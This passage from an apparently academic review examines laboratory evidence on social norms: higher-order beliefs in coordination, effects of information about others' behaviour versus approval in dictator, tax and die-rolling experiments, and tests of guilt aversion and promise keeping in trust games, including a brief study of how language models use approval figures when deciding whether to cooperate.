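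Suppose Ana has noticed the special sector and thinks Ben will pick it with probability q, and otherwise pick one of the two black ones at random. Picking the special sector wins with probability q and picking a black one wins with probability (1 − q)/2, so the special sector is better if q is above 1/3. The same threshold applies in the prediction task if she cares only about her average earnings. Her two choices should therefore agree, unless she thinks Ben will behave differently when he has to match her.

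Of those who had noticed the special sector, 76 per cent picked it in both of the other tasks. About 9 per cent picked black in both, presumably because they doubted that the other person had noticed it. Another 9 per cent picked the special sector in the prediction task but black in the coordination task. They expected Ben to find it when he played alone but did not count on him to choose it with them. The natural explanation is that they thought he would doubt *them*. Külpmann and Khantadze call this a failure due to higher-order beliefs. (Their first-order beliefs are about the other person's ability, which is yet another way of counting.)

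The 9 per cent of this group who chose this pattern are only about seven people. Külpmann and Khantadze showed that so many people were very unlikely to have chosen it by picking sectors at random. But people who have found the special sector twice are not picking at random, so a better comparison is with those who made the opposite switch, choosing black in the prediction task and the special sector in the coordination task. Two people did this, which the researchers' model cannot explain. If slips in both directions were equally common, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore provides weak evidence that doubts about doubts can prevent coordination, and better evidence that they usually don't.

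### How many steps people take

Most experiments on depth of reasoning have looked at how far people think through each other's strategies. Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 work on guessing games and a paper by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson started this literature. In a typical guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to pick at random should pick 33, someone who expects the others to pick 33 should pick 22, and the reasoning continues down to 0. A person's number therefore gives a rough idea of how many steps of reasoning she took.

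Terri Kneeland distinguished levels of rationality in an experiment published in 2015. A player reaches the first level if her choices make sense given some belief about the others, the second if they still make sense when she assumes that the others are rational, and so on. Külpmann and Khantadze report that 94 per cent of players reached the first level, 71 per cent the second, 44 per cent the third and 22 per cent the fourth. They also cite a game that Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed to make deep reasoning easy, in which 80 per cent of players still went no further than three levels.

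People may be able to reason through more steps than these numbers indicate. A player who could take five steps has no reason to do so if she thinks her opponents take two. In 2012, Marina Agranov and three co-authors showed that changing players' impressions of how well others reasoned changed how they played. Measured depth therefore partly reflects players' beliefs about other people, which makes it hard to use as an explanation of those beliefs.

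Still, few people seem to reason as far as equilibrium theory often requires. Calford and Chakraborty (2021), in *Higher-order Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, designed a four-player game in which players' moves reveal their first-order and higher-order beliefs about what the others want. The outcome that standard theory predicts occurred less than 5 per cent of the time.

The theory of global games seems to need far more steps than this, since the earlier example had a chain of about 25 layers. Frank Heinemann, Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested the theory in 2004 by having people play such a game, and several other teams followed. According to Külpmann and Khantadze, the results range from full support for the theory to full rejection.

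Even full support for the theory would reveal little about nested beliefs. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a private estimate of the return from a joint project, and staying out pays 6. The theory predicts that they will join only if they estimate a return above 12. But if Ana does no strategic reasoning and treats Ben's choice as a coin toss, she values joining at half the return, so she also joins only above 12. If she instead started from a return of 6, where joining cannot beat staying out, and reasoned three steps upward, her cutoff would be at most 6.6, far below the prediction.

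A failed test is hard to interpret too. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that the unique prediction depends on exactly how a model specifies people's higher-order beliefs. By changing those beliefs slightly, a theorist can make any choice that rational players could justify the model's only prediction.

### Nested beliefs or a direct cue

In the middle conditions, which used no loudspeaker, joint work rose from about 15 to about 50 per cent when bakers learned from the messenger that their partner had also heard the price. So publicity is more than a cue to act, and people respond to at least one layer of belief about what someone else knows. Bosworth, in *The Importance of Higher-order Beliefs to Successful Coordination*, found something similar in a modified stag hunt, where players were especially keen to invest if they believed others were optimistic that they would.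 Ana reasoned in the same way when she wondered how confident Ben was in her.

Beyond that layer, the evidence that people reason step by step is weak. One more layer from the messenger seems to have had little effect on the bakers, and few people in Kneeland's experiment reached the fourth level. *Human and nonhuman norms*, a paper on the psychology of norms, suggests that norms may start this way relatively rarely, because such reasoning is so demanding even for adults. A public event appears to save people this effort because they see that everyone can see it and treat all further questions about who knows what as settled.

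But Ana could also join simply because she has noticed over the years that people tend to act on public announcements. The loudspeaker would then make her think Ben is more likely to join, which is a first-order belief, and she would need no view about his beliefs. If De Freitas and colleagues asked her, she might agree that 18 layers of knowledge were justified, although they had played no part in her decision. Their participants judged beliefs without making any choices, and the choices that Thomas and colleagues recorded are not enough on their own to show which beliefs led to them.

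Thomas, DeScioli and Pinker tested whether embarrassment depends on what people believe others know. They had people sing Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" to a panel of judges, whom the singers could watch on a video feed. The feed was actually a recording. All the singers thought the judges were watching them, but some believed the judges did not know they were visible, while others believed the feed ran both ways, so the judges knew the singer could see them. The second group was much more embarrassed, so a belief about someone else's knowledge seems to have produced the effect. However, the experiment did not test coordination, and the two-way feed might have felt more like being face to face.

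The same approach could work for the butcher and the baker. Suppose both hear the price over the loudspeaker, but the baker learns that the butcher thinks she didn't hear it. If bakers still make hot dog buns as often as before, the loudspeaker is acting as a cue. If it works through their beliefs about the butcher, the share making buns should fall from about 85 per cent to about 50 per cent, the share observed when a messenger gave bakers the same beliefs.

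## Laboratory experiments on what others do and what others approve of

Beliefs about what others do and beliefs about what others approve of usually match, so it is hard to tell from everyday behaviour which one people act on. But they can differ where corruption is common, for example, because most people may condemn bribes and still pay them. In a laboratory, researchers can separate the two beliefs by choosing what to tell participants about other people.

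Many of these experiments use the dictator game, in which the dictator's partner makes no choices, so news about other dictators cannot affect what the dictator earns. If she gives less after hearing that they gave little, she must care about their behaviour for a reason other than her own earnings.

### When deeds and opinions conflict

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the Right Thing*, told dictators what other dictators had done, what those others thought one ought to do, or both. Each piece of information pointed towards either fairness or selfishness, and the two kinds sometimes conflicted. When they did, a dictator's expectations about what others did predicted her own choice. Her expectations about what others approved of had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for what she expected others to do.

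Bicchieri's theory explains part of this result. A dictator who learns that others praise equal splits but keep most of the money loses one of the two expectations the theory requires, so she should no longer want to share. But the theory also implies that approval should matter to dictators who do expect others to share, so it does less well at explaining a finding that approval has no effect.

However, the statistical control may hide some of the effect. If hearing that others approve of sharing makes Ana expect them to share, approval influences her through that expectation, and controlling for the expectation removes this influence from the estimate. d'Adda and colleagues object that news about what people gave is also evidence of what those people think is right, so it may have changed both expectations. They therefore reject the strong reading of the experiment, that only other people's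 behaviour matters.

In *Compliance by believing*, Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi found the same pattern in a different game with 216 students. Three players each take 15, 18 or 20 tokens from a total of 60, and a fourth gets whatever is left, which is nothing if the others all take 20. When players' beliefs about what the others would take conflicted with their beliefs about what the others thought right, their choices correlated with the first (p < 0.03) but not the second (p > 0.17). Players stated their beliefs after choosing, though, so some may have adjusted them to fit their choices.

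In another part of the experiment, each group voted on a non-binding rule before playing, and the vote had to be unanimous. Of the 18 groups whose members then played together, 17 voted for everyone to get 15. In these groups, 46 per cent of players took only 15, compared with 5 per cent in groups that had not voted. The unanimous votes clearly expressed approval of the rule, yet about half of the players still broke it. Faillo and colleagues attribute the improvement to expectations about behaviour, since fewer players expected the others to take 20 after a vote.

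They also conclude that Bicchieri's theory did less well than a rival in which people care whether others expect them to comply. But their test of her normative condition used only the 28 players who had followed the rule and expected others to follow it. Nearly all of them had made the same choice, which left little variation for normative expectations to explain.

### Hearing only about approval

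The experiment by d'Adda and colleagues gave people information about approval and none about behaviour. As in their model, a giver had €10 and the recipient received double whatever she gave. Before learning their roles, students in Milan saw a chart of what earlier participants had considered the most appropriate gift. The researchers had made the charts by selecting from real answers:

| Chart | Average gift considered right | Variance of the answers |
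|---|---|---|
| Baseline | €4.32 | 0.78 |
| Low average | €0.63 | 0.80 |
| High variance | €4.18 | 6.56 |

Givers who saw the low chart gave about €1.40 less than those who saw the baseline chart, a drop of almost half. A milder version of the low chart, with an average of €3.23, also reduced gifts. Information about approval can therefore have a large effect when people are told nothing about what others do.

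The high-variance chart did not significantly change the average gift, but it made gifts more spread out, as the model predicts when people disagree about what is right. The evidence is weak because each chart had only about 50 givers and the difference in spread had a p-value of 0.07.

In separate sessions, d'Adda and colleagues showed people a chart and then asked about their beliefs. The low chart reduced the gift that people thought others considered right from €4.02 with the baseline chart to €1.90. It also reduced the gift they expected others to give from €2.35 to €1.26, and the gift they themselves considered right from €3.64 to €3.09. The researchers infer that the chart affected giving mainly through perceived approval, because that belief changed most. But the gift people expected from others fell by a similar proportion, 46 per cent compared with 53 per cent for perceived approval,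 so givers who saw the low chart may have given less partly because they expected others to give less.

When these people then played, the charts had no effect on the average gift. Perhaps the questions made them think about what they themselves considered right, and this guided their choice. The time and effort of answering may also have weakened the charts' effect. The evidence about beliefs therefore comes from people whose average giving did not respond to the information, which makes it harder to explain why the other group's giving did.

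### What approval implies about behaviour

People who saw the baseline chart thought that others considered about €4 right but expected them to give little more than €2. They seem to have assumed that people often fail to do what they approve of. In *It's Not A Lie If You Believe It*, Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger (2019) measured this assumption by telling 300 people about an earlier experiment on lying. Of those told that most participants had not lied, 77 per cent inferred that most also disapproved of lying. Of those told that most participants disapproved of lying, only 48 per cent inferred that most had been honest.

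This difference could make behaviour look more important than it is. Suppose that people tell the truth only if they believe both that most others are honest and that most others disapprove of lying. Of those who hear that most others are honest, 77 per cent will believe both things, compared with 48 per cent of those who hear that most others disapprove of lying. Information about behaviour would then have a much stronger effect, even though the two beliefs are equally necessary. When the two kinds of information conflict, as they did for some of Bicchieri and Xiao's dictators, people may also dismiss the opinions as mere talk.

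Language models sometimes treat approval as a forecast of behaviour. Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, told Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer 30B what percentage of a community thought it good to cooperate, and ran each model 1,000 times per condition. In one game, cooperating gives the higher expected payoff only if the partner is less than two-thirds likely to cooperate. Without instructions on how to use the percentage, the models generally cooperated less as approval rose, and least when approval was between 65 and 90 per cent. When the prompt also mentioned a wish to conform and be consistent, cooperation generally rose with approval. In a prisoner's dilemma with that prompt, models that also had to state a belief endorsed cooperation more as approval rose, but almost never cooperated.

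### Convenient beliefs about lying

People can also use their expectations about others as excuses. In their main experiment, Bicchieri and colleagues had 724 people roll an electronic die online and report the result. Reporting a five earned 25 cents, and the researchers could not see the roll. Before rolling, some participants guessed whether most people in a similar study had lied for their own benefit, while others guessed whether most had said that doing so was OK. A correct guess earned another 25 cents.

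Everyone knew how the die task worked before guessing, but only some knew that they would be doing it themselves:

| Question | Knew they would roll | Guessed that most lied or approved | Reported a five |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others did | No | 38.1% | 21.4% |
| What others did | Yes | 62.7% | 40.5% |
| What others approved of | No | 34.9% | 38.0% |
| What others approved of | Yes | 39.4% | 40.2% |

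If everyone were honest, about 16.7 per cent would report a five. The figures in the first row therefore imply that about 6 per cent of people who had not rolled a five lied, compared with about 29 per cent in the second row. People who knew they would have a chance to lie were also much more likely to guess that most others had lied. This guess was wrong and lost them the bonus, because in the earlier session that the researchers used to check the answers, only 37 out of 100 people reported a five, including those who had really rolled one.

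Guesses about approval barely changed. Bicchieri and colleagues argue that people had no need to distort them, because believing that others disapprove of lying does not stop anyone from lying. Among those who guessed before knowing they would roll, 31 per cent of people who thought most others disapproved of lying went on to report a five, compared with 15 per cent of those who thought most others had been honest. Honest reporting would produce about the latter share.

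The evidence about lying, as opposed to beliefs, depends heavily on the 126 people in the first row, the only group with a low rate of reported fives. Even participants who answered no question beforehand reported a five 34.7 per cent of the time. The researchers' explanation is that people who have formed an honest belief about others' behaviour find it hard to replace it with a convenient one. This is plausible, but it means that answering one question about other people's honesty, before anything was at stake, prevented most of the lying.

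### Unfairness that can be hidden

*Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion* (Bicchieri and Chavez, 2013) studied people who knew that others would condemn what they did. It used a version of the ultimatum game in which a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The proposer could offer an equal split, offer $2 and keep $8, or let a coin decide between the two.

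When responders could see whether the proposer had used the coin, 4 of the 32 proposers chose to keep $8, compared with 16 when responders could not tell whether the proposer or the coin had chosen that split. Of the 15 of these 16 whose beliefs the researchers report, 11 considered the split unfair, and on average the 15 thought that 21 per cent of responders would call it fair. They held the normative expectation but ignored it once they could do so unnoticed, which Bicchieri and Chavez call norm evasion.

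Fear of rejection may explain much of the earlier restraint. An equal split was almost certain to be accepted, so asking for $8 paid more on average than offering one only if the chance of acceptance was above 5/8. The share of proposers who thought most responders would accept the $8 offer was 48 per cent when its source was visible and 71 per cent when it was hidden. In the hidden condition, beliefs about acceptance also predicted choices better than beliefs about fairness did. Approval seems to have influenced many proposers because responders could reject offers they disapproved of. In Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment the dictator's partner could not reject the split, which may be one reason approval had so little effect there.

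When use of the coin was visible, 14 proposers chose it. Of all the proposers, 81 per cent thought this was fair, compared with 52 per cent of responders. Proposers estimated that 76 per cent of responders would consider it fair. So people can hold self-serving beliefs about approval, although they did not in the die experiment. Responders' divided opinions about the coin may have made it easier for proposers to guess in their own favour. Opinion about lying was much less divided, with 83 out of 100 people disapproving.

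### A tax experiment with a different result

Atzori and Pelligra (2024), in *Framed Norms*, concluded that normative expectations affect tax compliance more than empirical ones. In their experiment, 130 people at Tilburg University earned money by doing sums and then declared their income for tax. They faced a 10 per cent chance of an audit and a fine for any income they had hidden. Before declaring, everyone outside the control group read one sentence about an earlier study:

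| What the message said about close to 60% of people | Share of income hidden |
|---|---|
| No message | 34.2% |
| They said people should declare the correct income | 34.2% |
| They declared the correct income | 52.2% |
| They said people should sometimes evade taxes | 55.6% |
| They declared less than the correct income | 37.7% |

People evaded more after hearing that others approved of evasion, but hearing that others approved of honesty made no difference. Surprisingly, people also evaded more after reading that most others had been honest. Atzori and Pelligra suggest that this message disappointed people who had expected even more honesty. Consistent with this, the control group guessed, on average, that 65 per cent of people in the room had declared correctly. But the news that close to 60 per cent had cheated should then have disappointed people far more, and it barely changed evasion.

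Chance is a more likely explanation for at least some of the pattern. Each message went to only about 26 people, and the researchers made several comparisons. The increase after the message approving of evasion had a p-value of 0.03 in a one-sided test and 0.07 in a test that does not assume a particular distribution. For the message about honest behaviour, the same tests gave 0.06 and 0.15. The pattern also conflicts with the participants' own beliefs. Those who expected more honesty from others evaded less, while beliefs about what others approved of did not significantly predict evasion.

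The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that approval matters more. *Taxpayers do not always follow the crowd* (Kleber, Gangl and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider evidence on social norms and tax as inconclusive.

### Personal norms

People may also do what others approve of because they approve of it themselves. Bašić and Verrina (2024), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, compared these motives in four games: a dictator game, a dictator game with a tax, an ultimatum game and a game in which a third party can punish. Participants rated every possible action online, once by their own opinion and once, in a version of the matching game, by society's. About four weeks later, they played the games in a laboratory. When they rated the actions, they did not know they would play the games.

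Personal norms remained a strong predictor of people's choices after the researchers accounted for social norms and money, both in each game separately and in all four combined. In most comparisons, a model with both kinds of norm predicted choices better than a model with only one.

Researchers who measure only beliefs about what society approves of may therefore attribute to those beliefs some of the influence of people's own views, since the two are correlated. The study's evidence is correlational because the experimenters did not change anyone's personal norms. But the long gap between the two parts makes it less likely that participants were simply trying to be consistent with their earlier ratings, and the result also held among those who said they did not remember those ratings perfectly.

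### Why the results differ

Approval may matter more when other people are watching. In one treatment, Bašić and Verrina let others scrutinise participants' choices. Social norms then predicted behaviour more strongly in two of the four games and in all four combined, while the influence of personal norms stayed about the same. This fits results from the ultimatum game, where many proposers became less fair once they could hide their actions.

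But visibility cannot explain everything. In the Milan experiment, givers moved coins between envelopes inside a box, and nobody else in the room could find out who had given what. Information about approval still changed their gifts by almost half. These givers had no separate information about others' behaviour, unlike Bicchieri and Xiao's dictators in the conflicting cases, so opinions were their best clue to both what others did and what they approved of.

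Information about approval may also encourage selfish behavior more than it discourages it. In the tax experiment, a message that approved of evasion seemed to increase it, while a message that approved of honesty had no effect. The Milan results are compatible with this, because the low chart gave people an excuse to keep more. However, all the givers saw a chart, so the results cannot show whether the low chart reduced generosity or the baseline chart increased it.

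Outside these experiments, people may respond to whichever information they happen to come across. *Words or deeds?* (Xiao and Bicchieri 2012) reports an experiment in which dictators could choose what to learn about others before deciding. When the information was free, most looked at it, and they were as likely to choose information about what others did as about what others approved of. More than 80 per cent would not pay even a very small amount to see either kind.

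## Laboratory experiments on meeting other people's expectations

Information about what a group does or approves of leaves out the person who stands to lose when someone breaks a norm. A diner who leaves no tip disappoints a waiter who expected 15 per cent. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) suggested in *Promises and Partnership* that this helps explain why people follow norms. The norm shapes what the waiter expects, and the diner tips because she would feel guilty about giving him less. This motive, called guilt aversion, depends on what she thinks he predicts she will leave, not on what she thinks he approves of.

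### A trust game with promises

In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, Ana can opt out, which gives her and Ben $5 each, or she can trust him. If she trusts him, he can either keep $14 and leave her with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gives her $12 unless it comes up one. If Ana gets nothing, she can't tell whether Ben kept the $14 or rolled a one. As in the earlier trust game, a guilt-averse Ben rolls if he thinks she was confident enough that he would.

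In some sessions Ben could first send Ana a written message, and in others Ana could write to Ben. The researchers also tried a version in which opting out paid each player $7. Each condition had 42 to 49 pairs. Everyone in Ben's role chose without knowing whether Ana had trusted him.

| Payoff from opting out | Messages | Ana trusted | Ben rolled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | None | 56% | 44% | 20% |
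| $5 | From Ben | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $5 | From Ana | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 | None | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | From Ben | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Letting Ben send a message made him more likely to roll, but letting the other player send one did not, probably because only Ben could promise to roll. Of the 48 people in Ben's role who promised to roll, 79 per cent did, compared with 33 per cent of the 43 who could have promised but didn't. Some of this gap may exist because people who already meant to roll were more willing to promise. But the researchers decided who could send messages, so the messages caused the overall increase in rolling.

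After choosing, people in Ben's role guessed the average probability of rolling that the partners who chose to trust had assigned to people in his role. Those who rolled guessed higher in all five conditions. When opting out paid $5 and nobody could write a message, the average guess was 54 per cent among those who rolled and 40 per cent among those who didn't. With the same $5 payment, but with Ben able to write, the averages were 73 and 45 per cent.

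Guilt aversion predicts this pattern, but it doesn't explain the effect of promises very well. When guessing what their partners expected, people who promised answered 63 per cent on average, and those who didn't answered 55 per cent. This 8-point difference seems too small to account for the 46-point difference in how often they rolled.

An alternative explanation is that people simply dislike lying. Charness and Dufwenberg argued against this by comparing the sessions in which Ben wrote messages with those in which Ana did. People with the same beliefs were about equally likely to roll in both, although Ben could make a promise only when he wrote the messages. However, the comparison involved only 88 people and relied on beliefs they reported after choosing.

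Another possible explanation is that people wanted to look good to the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a double-blind repeat of the experiment, in which individual choices were hidden from the experimenters as well. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

### The false consensus objection

Suppose Ben rolls out of generosity and doesn't care what Ana expects. He assumes that most people would do the same, and that Ana assumes so too. If a researcher asks him what Ana expected, he gives a high figure. A less generous person reasons the same way and gives a low one. Rolling and second-order beliefs will then be correlated, even though the beliefs didn't influence anyone's choice.

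This is the false consensus effect applied to beliefs about beliefs. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledged that their design could not rule it out.

In *Testing Guilt Aversion*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007) told people what their partners expected. In each of three games, the partner first guessed what people in the other role would do and could earn money for an accurate guess. The experimenters then showed this guess to the person making the choice. The partners didn't know that anyone would see their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate. If people dislike disappointing others, those who saw higher guesses should have been more generous.

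| Game | Pairs | Correlation between the partner's guess and generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 84 | −0.075 |
| Trust game in which Ben chooses how much to return | 88 | 0.085 |
| Charness and Dufwenberg's game, without messages | 44 | −0.071 |

In the last game, people who rolled had seen an average guess of 42 per cent, and people who didn't had seen 46 per cent. In the original experiment, people reported what they thought their partners expected, and the averages were 54 per cent for those who rolled and 40 per cent for those who didn't. Rolling was therefore clearly correlated with what people thought their partners expected, but not with the guesses they were shown.

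With only 44 pairs, that result alone is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.23. Pooling all three games narrows the range to about −0.14 to 0.13, so on average people responded weakly at most. In the version published in 2010, Ellingsen and colleagues reasonably conclude that guilt aversion is "smaller than previously thought". None of their games allowed messages, so they did not test whether promises work by raising expectations.

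In any study that asks people what others expect of them and compares the answers with what they did, a correlation might mean that beliefs influenced choices. But people might also have inferred the beliefs from their own choices, reported beliefs that made their choices look better, or been both generous and optimistic about others. Gary Charness, Luca Rigotti and Aldo Rustichini found evidence of such effects in a prisoner's dilemma in 2017. Beliefs matched behaviour much more closely among people who had already chosen than among people who had not played.

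Asking two people what they think their partners expect can help predict which of them is more likely to roll, but the correlation doesn't show whether either would behave differently if those expectations changed.

### People who respond in opposite directions

A correlation near zero is also ambiguous, because it is an average in which opposite responses to expectations can cancel out. Kiryl Khalmetski, Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner argued in 2015 that some people enjoy giving more than the recipient expects. Such a person may give less when the recipient expects more, because a pleasant surprise then costs too much.

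Suppose Ana always gives what the recipient expects, whether that is 2 or 6. Carla gives 4 to someone who expects 2, but nothing to someone who expects 6. Their gifts average 3 in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that expectations don't matter.

Khalmetski and his co-authors tested this by asking each dictator how much she would give at several levels of recipient expectation. The overall correlation was again close to zero. Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi (2016), in *Public goods games and psychological utility*, report that among dictators with a statistically significant response, about 70 per cent gave more when the recipient expected more and about 30 per cent gave less.

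This is good evidence that people differed in ways that Ellingsen and colleagues' averages did not show. The evidence that the two groups' responses fully cancel out is weaker. If everyone else ignored expectations, the 30 per cent would have had to respond more than twice as strongly as the 70 per cent to bring the average effect to zero. The average effect may instead have been positive but too small for the experiment to detect.

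Dhami and colleagues used the same approach in a two-player public goods game, in which both players decide how much to pay into a common fund. This time, contributions rose on average with the partner's expectation. Among people with a statistically significant response, 95 per cent were mainly guilt-averse.

The public goods game allows another explanation, however. Someone who expects a large contribution from her partner may well be planning to make one herself. A player who learns of her expectation might therefore contribute more because of his first-order belief that she will contribute a lot, rather than to avoid letting her down. This can't happen in a dictator game, since the recipient makes no choice.

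### Keeping one's word

The experiments that told participants their partner's guess did not establish why people keep promises. Breaking a promise usually means both going back on one's word and disappointing someone who relied on it. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated the two by switching partners after the promise.

In Vanberg's experiment, 192 students in Jena exchanged messages in pairs, and most promised to roll if they got the chance. The computer then picked one member of each pair to decide whether to roll, and gave half of these deciders a new partner. The payoffs were the same as in Charness and Dufwenberg's game. The deciders knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had received, but the partners did not know whether a switch had taken place.

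Suppose Ben promises Ana that he will roll, but is then paired with Dina, who received the same promise from someone else. Dina expects as much from him as Ana would have. If Ben keeps promises to avoid disappointing people, he should be as likely to roll for Dina as for Ana. He should be less likely to roll for Dina if he wants to keep his own word, since he promised her nothing.

Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2020), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, repeated the test with 226 students in Rome. They returned to the original trust game, in which only Ben can write and he sends a single message. The two experiments gave these results for people who had promised to roll, with beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1:

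| Partner at the time of the decision | Belief about partner's expectation, Vanberg | Rolled, Vanberg | Belief about partner's expectation, Di Bartolomeo and colleagues | Rolled, Di Bartolomeo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person they had promised | 0.80 | 73% | 0.70 | 74% |
| Someone who had received another person's promise | 0.76 | 54% | 0.67 | 70% |
| Someone who had received no promise | 0.62 | 52% | 0.54 | 59% |

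In Jena, people were much less likely to roll for a new partner than for their old one, even when the new partner expected almost as much. They thought a new partner expected more if she had received a promise from someone else, but this barely affected whether they rolled. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their word regardless of what others expect.

The results from Rome favour guilt aversion. People were about as likely to roll for a new partner who had received a promise from someone else as for the person they had made a promise to, but they were less likely to roll for someone who had received no promise (p = 0.036).

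Di Bartolomeo and colleagues explain the conflict between the two experiments by the kind of promise students could make. In Jena, two students could promise each other the same thing before either knew who would decide, so they may have felt bound by an agreement, which a one-way promise doesn't create. This is plausible, but the experiments also used different games, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered.

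The results also conflict less about the effect of expectations than they appear to. Vanberg's bottom row contains only 56 decisions, so the two-point gap between it and the row above has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, wide enough to include an effect as large as the 11 points found in Rome. The results differ more on the effect of a person's own promise, which was 19 points in Jena and 4 in Rome.

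### Predictions and legitimate demands

Ben might also roll because he thinks Ana has a right to expect it. In *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms*, Andrighetto, Grieco and Tummolini (2015) tried to find out whether people respond to expectations they consider legitimate or to mere predictions. They also tried to rule out fear of punishment or disapproval as a motive.

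They changed the trust game so that Ana would find out whether Ben had rolled. In some sessions, after Ana had made her choice, they privately offered Ben a way to deceive her. He could take €13, €1 less than the most he could get, and leave her with nothing while she believed that he had rolled and been unlucky. If Ben's only reason to roll is what Ana would think of him, he should take this offer, so if he rolls anyway, for €10, he must have another reason.

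When Ben could write to Ana but had no way to deceive her, 21 of 39 people rolled. When he could also deceive her by taking a secret exit, 13 of 40 rolled and 8 took the exit. The share who openly kept the money was nearly the same in both cases, which suggests that those who took the exit would otherwise have rolled to protect their reputations. But 70 per cent of messages contained a promise when there was no exit, compared with 43 per cent when there was one. People wrote their messages before hearing about the exit, so this difference arose by chance, and it may explain part of the drop in rolling.

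About a third of people therefore complied even though they could have cheated without Ana knowing. To find out why, Andrighetto and colleagues asked them about several beliefs after they had chosen. These were the correlations with rolling among the 40 people who could write and deceive:

| Belief reported by people in Ben's role | Correlation with rolling | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| How many people in Ana's role predicted that Ben would roll | −0.105 | 0.52 |
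| How many people in Ana's role felt entitled to it | 0.289 | 0.07 |
| How many others in Ben's role thought they ought to roll | 0.331 | 0.04 |
| Whether they themselves thought they ought to roll | 0.287 | 0.07 |

Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that people comply because they see others' demands as legitimate, not because they want to avoid disappointing them. This would support Bicchieri's view that normative expectations can motivate people who face no sanction.

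The evidence for this is thin. With 40 people, each correlation could be off by about 0.3 in either direction. The false consensus objection also applies to beliefs about entitlement, because someone who rolled out of a sense of duty may assume that others recognise the same duty. People's own views predicted rolling about as well as what they believed Ana's views were, so a personal normative belief could explain the result. The experiment is stronger evidence that some people comply when unobserved than that they do so because of what others think they ought to do.

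When Ben could write but had no secret exit, however, rolling correlated strongly with what he thought Ana predicted (0.487) and not significantly with what he thought she felt entitled to. Andrighetto and colleagues attribute this to concern about Ana's opinion of him. They also repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's original game with messages, seating players in the two roles in separate rooms, and found a correlation of 0.222, which was not significant. This estimate is too imprecise to contradict the original result.

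### A partner's expectation or the usual behaviour

Even when an experiment changes beliefs, their effect on behavior can be unclear. In 2017, Loukas Balafoutas and Matthias Sutter told dictators how much their recipients had received in the past. A dictator who learns that her recipient is used to large gifts will probably think he expects another. This avoids the false consensus objection because the experimenters create the difference in beliefs. But the information also suggests that large gifts are common, so a dictator who responds to it may only want to do what others do.

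Danilov, Khalmetski and Sliwka (2021), in *Descriptive Norms and Guilt Aversion*, prove that this problem is general. If people are unsure what is usual, someone who cares only about conforming will respond to a partner's expectation, because it is a clue to how others behave. Likewise, someone who cares only about her partner's expectation will respond to news about how others behave, because it is a clue to what he expects. Telling people only what their partner expects, or only how others behave, therefore can't reveal which motive they have.

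In a dictator game run by Danilov and colleagues, each dictator divided €14 twice, with a different recipient each time. Before the second decision, she saw what other dictators in her session had given on average and what her new recipient had guessed that average would be. Since she already knew the actual average, she could learn little more from the guess about what was usual, so any response to it should reflect a wish to meet the recipient's expectation.

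Across 121 dictators, each extra euro in the average raised gifts by €0.38, while each extra euro in the recipient's guess raised them by only €0.01. But the guesses went as high as €13.85, while the averages never exceeded €4.82. Among the 64 dictators whose recipients' guesses fell within the range of the averages, each extra euro in the guess raised gifts by €0.36, and each extra euro in the average raised them by €0.56.

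The researchers then tested four points at which an expectation might stop having this effect, and found a clear change only at the amount the dictator had given earlier. Each extra euro that the recipient expected raised the gift by about €0.29 below that amount, but lowered it by about €0.17 above it. So a dictator who had given €4 tended to give less if she learned that her new recipient expected €2, but she did not give more if he expected €6.

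A second experiment replaced the average gift with the guess of an unrelated recipient. This guess was as good a clue to usual behaviour as that of the dictator's own recipient, but the dictator could not let the unrelated person down. When their own recipient's expectation was below their earlier gift, dictators gave about €0.13 less for each euro by which the expectation was lower. They showed no clear response to the unrelated recipient's expectation. Guilt aversion therefore seems to exist apart from conformity, although it is weak. Expectations above the earlier gift had no reliable effect this time, so the evidence that high expectations reduce giving is weaker than the evidence that they fail to increase it.

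Other experiments that Danilov and colleagues review also found that people disregard demands they consider excessive. Balafoutas and Helena Fornwagner found in 2017 that dictators gave more when recipients expected more, but only up to a level that differed between dictators. Beyond that level, a substantial share of dictators gave less. This may be another reason why Ellingsen and colleagues found no correlation, since their recipients expected more than dictators gave on average.

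People also respond selectively to what others in their own position expect. Charness, Naef and Sontuoso (2019), in *Opportunistic Conformism*, told trustees, the people in Ben's role, how many trustees a sample of their peers thought would share. Trustees who had thought most others would share became more selfish after hearing that their peers expected little sharing, but those who had thought most would be selfish did not become more generous after hearing that their peers expected a lot of sharing.

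If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, a diner who planned to tip 10 per cent would give little or nothing extra to a waiter who expects 15, but may well give less to one who expects 5. Guilt aversion would then do more to weaken a generous norm when expectations fall than to establish one when they rise. These experiments paired anonymous strangers, though, and people may feel more guilt towards those they know. In a dictator game that Alexander Morell reported in 2019, the recipient's expectation had a stronger effect when the two players belonged to the same group.

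## Experiments on punishing those who break a norm

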